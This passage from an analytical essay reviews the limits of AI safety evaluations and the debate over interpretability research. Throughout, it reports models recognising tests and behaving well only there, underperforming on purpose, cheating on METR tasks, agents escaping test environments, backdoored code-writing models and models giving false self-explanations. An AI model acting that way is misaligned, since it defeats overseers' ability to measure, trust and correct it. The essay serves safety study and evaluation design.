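Elicitation has to be adequate too. If a model fails at a cyberattack three hundred times, testers can put an upper bound on its success rate with the prompts and tools they used. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker with better tools, as the Naptime result shows. More trials with the same poor tools would make the testers more confident in the bound without making it apply to that attacker.

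Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other n(1 − r) trials give any information about its conduct elsewhere, and the bound becomes:

p < 3 ÷ (n(1 − r))

With 300 trials and a model that recognises 90% of them, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If the model recognises them all, the trials set no limit, however many the testers run. Testers usually don't know *r*, so they can't simply correct for it.

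### Why misuse is easier to assess than autonomous action

These assumptions are easier to defend when the danger is a human attacker. Testers then only need to be better than the attacker at finding and using the model's dangerous abilities, even if they don't find its true limit. A developer can arrange this by, for example, giving testers a version that hasn't had safety training and letting them train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product.

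That advantage disappears if an attacker steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. It may also be too small against a government with its own experts and a large budget. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could meet the standard in principle, at least against amateurs, but that the 2024 evaluations didn't. They considered it extremely likely that those evaluations overlooked important threats or failed to bring out models' full abilities.

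With an autonomous system, testers have no human attacker to outdo, and the system might use its own abilities better than the testers can. It might also underperform on purpose. Further training can sometimes undo this, but only where people can supply examples of good performance, which they can't do for a type of attack that only the AI has thought of.

Some researchers set traps called honeypots, in which a system seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. The results are asymmetric, as they are with abilities, because researchers learn something important if the system takes the bait, but if it doesn't, it may be harmless or may have spotted the trap.

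To forecast dangerous capabilities, the main developers' safety plans rely on precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that a model should acquire first. If a model lacks the precursors, the developer assumes that it is safe to train a somewhat more powerful one. This works only if the precursors come first and the gap is long enough to run a test before the dangerous capability appears. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to be sure of either. One underlying improvement might bring both skills at once, and a new training method or better scaffolding could close the gap without warning.

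A missed forecast is less serious for misuse, because testers can still examine the finished model before release. Testing at that point may be too late for an autonomous system, because a powerful misaligned model could escape control during training or while the company was using it internally.

Barnett and Thiergart still see several uses for evaluations. Society can use the results as a warning about jobs that companies are likely to automate. The results also give governments agreed facts to argue from, and an alarming result can build support for restrictions. Evaluations can also show "the latest point at which action must be taken". Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate answer to the question of what would keep AI systems safe. Their suggestions include better security and outside auditors with the same access as the developer's staff. These would improve testing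 but would not remove its basic limits.

### METR's time horizons as a test of the paper

Apollo Research was more hopeful in *The Evals Gap* (2024). It agreed that the available evaluations fell short of what high-stakes decisions required, but treated this as a gap that more work could narrow. Two years of work at METR provide some evidence for both views.

METR is best known for its time horizons, which measure a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR records how long skilled professionals take on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the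 tasks it completes.

The method needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

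METR lost its upper bound because its tasks had become too easy to show the limits of the models' abilities. Barnett and Thiergart stressed a somewhat different problem, which is that models may have hidden abilities that testers fail to bring out. METR's problem is easier to solve because testers can write harder tasks, but they have to keep doing so faster than the models improve.

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty. Its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how many of the runs in which the model had cheated METR counted as successes. Counting more of them made the horizon longer. That range is too wide to use for deciding what Sol couldn't do.

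Even 11.3 hours is more than three times METR's estimate of about three hours for GPT-5, released the previous August, so the evidence for progress on these tasks doesn't depend on how METR treats cheating. The result doesn't show whether Sol is better than Opus 4.6, because 11.3 hours is slightly below Opus's estimate and 270 hours is far above it. The difference between the two scores also shows that Sol cheated on enough important tasks to change the measurement greatly. A customer who plans to leave Sol unsupervised might care more about the cheating than about the time horizon.

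The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. Growth is very fast on either figure, but extending the two trends for several years gives very different forecasts.

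METR has since worked on the problem. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did worse on tasks where success takes judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

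Another approach measures how much a model speeds up people's work on a fixed task, rather than the longest task the model can do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method can compare two models even if both would exceed the ceiling of the longest-task measure. It covers only one task, and it can't show the most that a better user could get out of either model.

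The forecasting claim has held up only partly. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that anyone could reliably predict the specific abilities of future models, and a steady trend in task length doesn't show which dangerous skill will arrive next. But it is useful for developers to know that models will probably handle longer tasks next year.

Evidence from ordinary work is more awkward for METR. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should do considerably better. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Barnett and Thiergart mostly worried about the opposite error, that a test would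 make a model look too weak. Their point about question sets applies to both errors, because success on tidy tasks isn't a lower bound for success on untidy ones.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, comes close to calling the measure worthless, writing that it "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace much of the workforce or threaten human survival, and that it is hard to say what it does show of any substance. He objects to the unrealistic tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used. These are good reasons not to use the chart to predict when AI will reach a given ability. But OpenAI's figures for real tasks also rose, from 23% in March to 46% in October for the shorter ones. The models do seem to have been improving quickly, as METR's chart indicated, even if it exaggerated how much they could do outside the test.

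### Who has to prove what

Every evaluation therefore depends on assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that any developer using evaluations to argue that its model is safe should have to publish its assumptions and defend each one to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions about existing models and are much more optimistic about defending them when the threat is human attackers than when it is autonomous AI.

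| Assumption | If the danger is human misuse | If the danger is autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Possibly defensible, but hard against a government | Much harder, because the AI may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the test task would fail the real one | Possibly defensible with expert knowledge | Unclear how anyone could defend it |
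| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly defensible if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how anyone could defend it |

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities depend on seven more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could track everything that goes into making models more capable, if they reported it honestly. But they say no one can currently show that precursor skills are necessary for dangerous ones, or that they appear early enough to give warning. Forecasters might earn trust through a good record, but they don't have one yet, and there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one.

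Under the proposed rules, a government could halt development if evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart present this requirement as a practical way to increase transparency, but they also believe nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions. If they are right, the requirement would stop work on any system that might be dangerous on its own, no matter how well it did in its tests.

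A supporter of continued development can accept everything the paper says about evaluations, including that they are insufficient, and still reject the halt. With the earlier values of 1 for releasing a safe model and −10 for releasing a dangerous one, release makes sense if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Suppose the evaluations are clean but weak, and reasonable experts put the chance anywhere from 0.5% to 20%. Development then stops if the developer has to prove that the chance is below 9%, and continues if a regulator has to prove that it is above 9%, because neither of them can prove it from these results.

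The threshold also depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model is worth −1,000, the acceptable chance of danger falls to about 0.1%, and even the most optimistic expert in the example would have to stop. This is why pessimists want the burden to fall on the developer. Their opponents can reply that a halt has downsides too, especially if it binds only the careful companies. Barnett and Thiergart avoid part of that objection by proposing a regulation instead of asking one company to stop, but a national regulation would not bind foreign rivals.

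A recent case resembles this example. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years' progress in one. The company said in August 2026 that its models hadn't reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own AI. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line, so people who require proof that it hasn't would want the precautions now, while those who require proof that it has would still be waiting. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

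The effect of an evaluation on a decision also depends on the burden of proof. Like the pessimist in the earlier example, a regulator who requires proof of safety will say no whatever a weak test shows. If development continues by default, a bad score on the same test may lead the regulator to stop it. Evaluations can thus matter more to decisions under the permissive rules MIRI opposes than under the strict ones it wants. Barnett and Thiergart would probably still run them under strict rules, because they say evaluations provide useful information even when nobody can justify the assumptions.

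### Safety cases

Other dangerous industries already put the burden of proof on the company, often by requiring a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Evaluations can supply part of the argument, as can monitoring or barriers that would contain the model if it misbehaved. A developer might therefore make a case without showing that the model is incapable of harm.

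In September 2026, after several of its AI agents had broken out of their test environments, OpenAI accepted part of this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability adds complexity.

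OpenAI's guidelines resemble *Declare and Justify* more in procedure than in standard of proof. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must write a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. This is roughly what Barnett and Thiergart wanted to happen when an assumption fails, except that the people who decide work for the company.

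The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model, whether inside OpenAI or by customers. By November the company had gone further, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also describes defence in depth, with isolation and monitoring to limit the damage if training fails to make a model behave well.

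In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it carried out its full list. He didn't think this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but he added that this was no reason not to do it.

Outside testers are now examining some of OpenAI's assumptions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against the company. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because a lack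 of observed sabotage is weak evidence if nobody could have detected it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.

OpenAI's leaders have since endorsed a general burden of proof. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. For the first such level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They haven't said how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

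## Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's case against interpretability research

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that looking inside AI models is usually a bad use of researchers' time. People often justify this research by pointing to the limits of behavioural tests. Segerie, who later co-founded CeSIA, had taught interpretability and felt he had steered too many students into it. His post began as a reply to Neel Nanda's list of 20 theories of impact, or accounts of how the research could reduce the risk from AI, and he rejected nearly all of them.

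Segerie came closer to calling interpretability worthless than Yudkowsky or Soares did. He wrote that the video-makers AI Explained and Rob Miles had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. But he said at the top of the post that he had erred towards claims that were "too strong", so that readers would dispute particular points. He called interpretability research "commendable" and concluded that a "non-zero amount of researchers" should probably do it.

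### Three objections

Segerie's broadest claim was that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He went through Nanda's list of goals and named a more direct way to reach most of them. To find out whether a model is safe to release, auditors already question it and study its answers. People who want developers to cooperate can work on governance. Anyone who wants to convince sceptics that a model can deceive people can show it doing so.

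Deception is the hardest case for this argument, because a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test. Segerie replied that auditing for deception with interpretability was out of reach. He cited the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which Hubinger thought only the top two would help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two and had already found negative results at level four.

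He also doubted that better tools would be enough. A deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Hubinger compared such a model to a robot that cleans a factory and has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might do it if given the chance. A complete list of a network's parts also wouldn't show which ones are dangerous. A part that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

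Segerie preferred to keep models reasoning in plain English so that people could read their plans. This works only if dangerous planning has to appear in the text. He put the chance that something like this hypothesis would hold at about 60%, while the researcher who had proposed it put the chance at 20%.

His third objection was that interpretability predicts future systems poorly. Nanda had pointed to induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, as evidence that models can acquire a skill suddenly during training. Segerie replied that ordinary measurements had revealed the jump. Researchers kept asking the model to copy a random sequence, and at some point it began to succeed. Interpretability added only that induction heads had appeared at the same time. He asked readers for any case in which interpretability had come before the discovery. This is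 a good objection to interpretability as a forecasting tool, but an explanation that comes after a discovery can still help people fix a fault.

### Why the central claim concerns marginal value

Most of these objections compare interpretability with something else. An invented example shows what such a comparison can establish. Suppose a model has 100 faults. Behavioural tests catch 70 of them and interpretability catches 40, but 35 of those 40 are among the 70 already caught. Interpretability therefore adds:

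40 − 35 = 5 faults

Behavioural tests alone catch 70, and adding interpretability raises the total to 75. If spending the same money on more behavioural tests would raise it to 78, interpretability is a poor buy, and Segerie would be right to recommend the extra tests. Interpretability still isn't worthless, because it catches 5 that the developer would otherwise have missed.

Comparing how many faults each method catches doesn't settle which one to fund. In this example, interpretability catches 40 and the tests catch 70, but the totals would be the same if interpretability caught all 30 of the faults that the tests missed and only 10 that they had found. It would then catch 30 additional faults and be much the better one to fund. Segerie's "better to do it without it" is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a method can be worse than its rival at every task and still be worth adding.

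The answer also changes with the amount already spent. If the first batch of extra tests missed the 5 faults that interpretability can find, and a second batch would catch only 3 more, the developer should buy interpretability next. Segerie's strongest evidence was about crowding in interpretability research. At the end of a training programme for AI safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. He reported that hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as others. He wrote that interpretability was "not such a bad egg, but opportunity costs can be huge". This argument is much stronger when many people already work on interpretability than when few do.

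Deception could reverse the comparison. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the tests might catch only 30 faults. If 15 of these are among the 40 that interpretability still catches, interpretability adds 25 that the tests miss. But this assumes that interpretability works on a deceptive model, which Segerie denied. His case therefore depends heavily on the claim that auditing for deception is out of reach, which is one of the claims he later softened.

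### Segerie's review of his own claims

Around the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed the post and rated how likely each of its claims was to be right.

| Claim in 2023 | His later confidence | His comment |
|---|---|---|
| It is probably better to do things without interpretability | 30–70% | Still basically right, but perhaps not in the future |
| Interpretability predicts future systems poorly | Over 90% | He knew of no reliable prediction |
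| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | "a little bit too strong" |
| Useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | They probably wouldn't make AI much more capable |

To support the first claim, he said he couldn't name one mechanistic interpretability technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of how its components work.

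He replaced the third claim with "Auditing Deception without Interpretability is currently much simpler". The new claim concerns interpretability's marginal value at the time and leaves open whether it could eventually suffice for such audits. His evidence was that the first major audits of deception had used behavioural methods, including a demonstration by Apollo Research that needed only prompts. He was writing before Anthropic's 2025 audit, in which access to a model's internals helped investigators find a planted objective.

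One experiment had surprised Segerie. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Segerie wanted to know whether this would work on a model that nobody had trained to misbehave.

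Segerie also admitted that he had been uncharitable about the indirect benefits of understanding models, but he did not change his mind about priorities. He still thought DeepMind and OpenAI had reduced risk much more by publishing safety policies and evaluating their systems than by doing interpretability research.

### The first replies

In a comment on Segerie's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood what it was. He thought interpretability was the most promising route to a principled understanding of neural networks and that this was reason enough to pursue it, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. Ngo's comparison is a good reason not to demand a detailed plan from basic research. But other research might also have unforeseen uses, so a funder can't use the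 comparison to decide how much to spend on interpretability.

Abram Demski, who was considering interpretability work, said the post had mostly not dissuaded him. Much of Segerie's case was that existing work was unimpressive, and Demski replied, "We can just do better work." He still thought everyone entering the field would benefit from reading the post.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on creating abilities that later safety methods could use. For instance, if researchers could identify what a model was thinking about, two AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's hidden reasoning as well as stated arguments. Shah wanted to try interpretability on practical tasks, even if other methods currently did better, because a researcher who had misunderstood the model would fail at them. He and Nanda later took part in such a test, with disappointing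 results.

### The tests of sparse autoencoders

By early 2025 many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people can recognise.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether these features helped with a practical task, detecting when a user wanted help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training). The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as requests for synonyms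 of the key words in a harmful question.

The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity at a chosen point by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers measured how often a detector would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

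The researchers had expected features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few real concepts should not depend on accidental patterns in its training data. But the best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the single feature and the linear probe.

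The autoencoders also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on chat data, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar giveaways before running the main comparison. The linear probe outperformed the sparse autoencoders with a near-perfect score, but it probably benefited from the correction too, so the autoencoders may have contributed to that score.

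Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, measured marginal value more directly. They built detectors that combined several methods, then tested whether adding sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improved them. SAEs sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but the researchers couldn't find a combination including SAEs that consistently beat the best mixture of other methods. The researchers could also spot flawed datasets by simpler means. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong rival method.

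The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. Smith and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study in which sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse. But if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, supporters should have found clear wins more easily. The DeepMind team moved its effort elsewhere and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though it explicitly said they weren't useless.

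These results support Segerie's doubts about one popular tool, but not his broader claim that people should do without interpretability. The linear probe that outperformed that tool is also an interpretability method, since it reads the model's internal numbers, and it takes less compute. Smith and colleagues expected that developers could already use linear probes to monitor their most advanced models for unsafe behaviour.

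### Hendrycks and Hiscott on mechanistic interpretability

Two months later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". They argued that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't make forecasts by following each molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they reasoned that if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

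Their history of the field lists disappointing results. Saliency maps are pictures that supposedly show which parts of an image a model relied on. One kind barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the model's layers with random numbers. Another team thought it had found what one part of a language model responded to, but the pattern disappeared when the team tried different text. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

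The argument from size is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in terms people can understand. Ryan Greenblatt had made a similar point in reply to Segerie, estimating that a good enough explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200,000 pages. But safety researchers often need to answer a much smaller question. For example, the linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly without explaining Gemma.

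Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that partial methods can work. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to alter the model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped to develop it, and they say his group has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. In 2023 Segerie jokingly held up Hendrycks as an example to follow because he was "not doing interp". But representation engineering also involves reading the model's internal numbers, so it counts as interpretability in the broad sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott oppose trying to build up an explanation from individual neurons and circuits, though they want to "scale down" the resources for that research rather than end it.

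The newsletter version of the essay opens by saying that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, so readers could easily draw a broader conclusion than the DeepMind team's announcement supported. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that this applied to sparse autoencoders. The team planned to continue other interpretability research, including studies of models trained to deceive. Nanda has since changed the direction of his own work.

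### Potts's defence

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answered several kinds of sceptic. He responded to the argument from complexity by pointing out that people built neural networks and can rerun them under controlled conditions, and that biologists haven't given up on a harder subject.

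He gave examples to critics who said that interpretability had produced no improvements. In 2013, two researchers used a new way of examining an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads later helped engineers design new kinds of language model. These examples count against the claim that returns are "roughly nonexistent", but they are gains in capability, so someone who wants AI to be safer could accept them all and still agree with Segerie.

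Potts conceded that he still had no safety success story to point to. He discussed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt, without using mechanistic analysis.

He then said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also make "a serious long-term investment in interpretability", because he expected those tests to fail as the stakes rose and models faced more determined attacks. Segerie could accept the testing, but the investment is a bet that interpretability will improve before behavioural tests fail.

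Potts supported the bet by recalling that neural networks and number theory once looked like dead ends. That is a reason not to dismiss an unfashionable field outright, but he chose his examples from fields that succeeded, and many others stayed obscure.

### Comparisons in 2026

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues, many of them interpretability researchers, still called the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested". Like Segerie, they asked whether people could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability. Two comparisons published earlier that year partly answer this question.

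*AuditBench* (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. It then tested an AI investigator with different tools. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with behavioural tools, especially ones that used other AI models to write varied prompts. This result agrees with Segerie's revised claim that auditing without interpretability is simpler for now.

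In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model gives a false account of itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts like its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to describe a false one, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

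| Extra information | Accuracy when the model learned no explanation | Accuracy when it explained truthfully | Accuracy when it explained falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

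Relevance patching estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the model's answer. Circuit tracing tries to map the steps the model took to reach it. The margins of error are about two percentage points, so neither circuit tracing nor the sparse autoencoders reliably helped. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator, and raised its accuracy to only one or two points above relevance patching.

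Segerie's advice held up when the models were truthful, because the investigator did at least as well by asking them as by looking inside. When the models gave false explanations, asking did not help, but relevance patching still added nearly four points. These models were small, followed simple rules and had learned their false explanations by rote, so a model that deceives on purpose could be much harder to read. Looking inside helped more when the investigator had less behaviour to learn from. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's advantage grew to about ten points for the models that explained falsely or not at all.

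## Neel Nanda's case for interpretability as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, whose list of theories of impact Segerie criticized, leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a personal post in May 2025, he conceded much of the critics' case. He did not expect current research, on interpretability or anything else, to produce a highly reliable way to check that a superintelligent system was safe. He still wanted people to invest in interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several.

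Nanda tentatively took "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which is about as demanding as the bottom row of the earlier table. He had once believed the argument he was now rejecting, which is that a deceptive AI can easily fake its words but not its thoughts, so people can trust an advanced system only if they can read its internals.

### Why he doubts that anyone can rule out deception

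Interpretability methods miss things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, and the tools for separating these concepts make errors. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

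A full list of concepts wouldn't explain how the model uses them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours two months after his post, Nanda described how a model might answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan played. The model looks up the athlete, but it may also favour "basketball" because the word "Jordan" makes that answer likelier, or because basketball is a common sport. Nanda thinks models combine some tidy mechanisms with many minor rules of thumb like these. He guesses that deception would be among the tidy mechanisms, but he can't be sure.

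It is hard to prove that deception is absent, because researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may have overlooked one. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One commenter on his post suggested running only the 99.9% that people understood. Another replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that a superintelligence might be able to hide something in a system people thought they understood.

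Researchers also lack a ground truth, or known correct answers to check their findings against. When a model makes a false statement, it may be lying, mistaken or following a rule of thumb. Without a set of known lies, nobody can measure how often a lie detector is right.

Nanda illustrates how this misleads people with an experiment in which researchers altered a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have edited a stored fact. Later work suggested that they had only overridden it. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model answered Rome. Both explanations fit the first result, but the difference matters for safety because an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge of weapons more easily than deleted knowledge.

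Nanda was not very confident in his forecast. He said he couldn't predict what would happen if huge numbers of AI systems started doing interpretability research, which he thought was fairly likely before superintelligence.

### The double standard

Nanda complained that people made an "isolated demand for rigor" of behavioural tests. They noticed that these tests couldn't rule out deception and concluded that safety required interpretability, without asking whether interpretability could rule it out. He thought behavioural methods had more potential than this argument allowed. Testers can read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, or edit it so that the model continues as if it had already concluded that it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies.

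One commenter thought the different standards were partly justified. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, those answers can't distinguish them. But if the two would act differently in some future situation, their internal numbers must differ somewhere, so the evidence exists inside the model even when it doesn't appear in the tests. This is a good reason to study internals, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the difference, and Nanda's doubts are about finding it.

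### What Amodei promised

Nanda wrote his post partly in response to Amodei's essay. Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it alongside other methods, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again.

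Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years, by about 2030 to 2035, it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before interpretability reached that point. He wanted more researchers in the field, and export controls on chips to give democracies a lead, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up.

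Nanda and Amodei disagree less than it first appears. Nanda originally presented his post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable way to detect deception. After rereading Amodei's essay, he added a correction because Amodei hadn't explicitly said that. Expecting the tools to catch most problems by 2027 is also compatible with Nanda's view that they will miss more than one in a thousand. The two still disagree about the longer term, because Nanda sees no path to reliably diagnosing a superintelligence without a major breakthrough. But Amodei did say that success was not all-or-nothing and that each advance would improve the odds, which is also Nanda's reason for continuing the research.

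### The jobs he leaves to interpretability

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. He thought that even finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be very helpful, and he had three main uses in mind.

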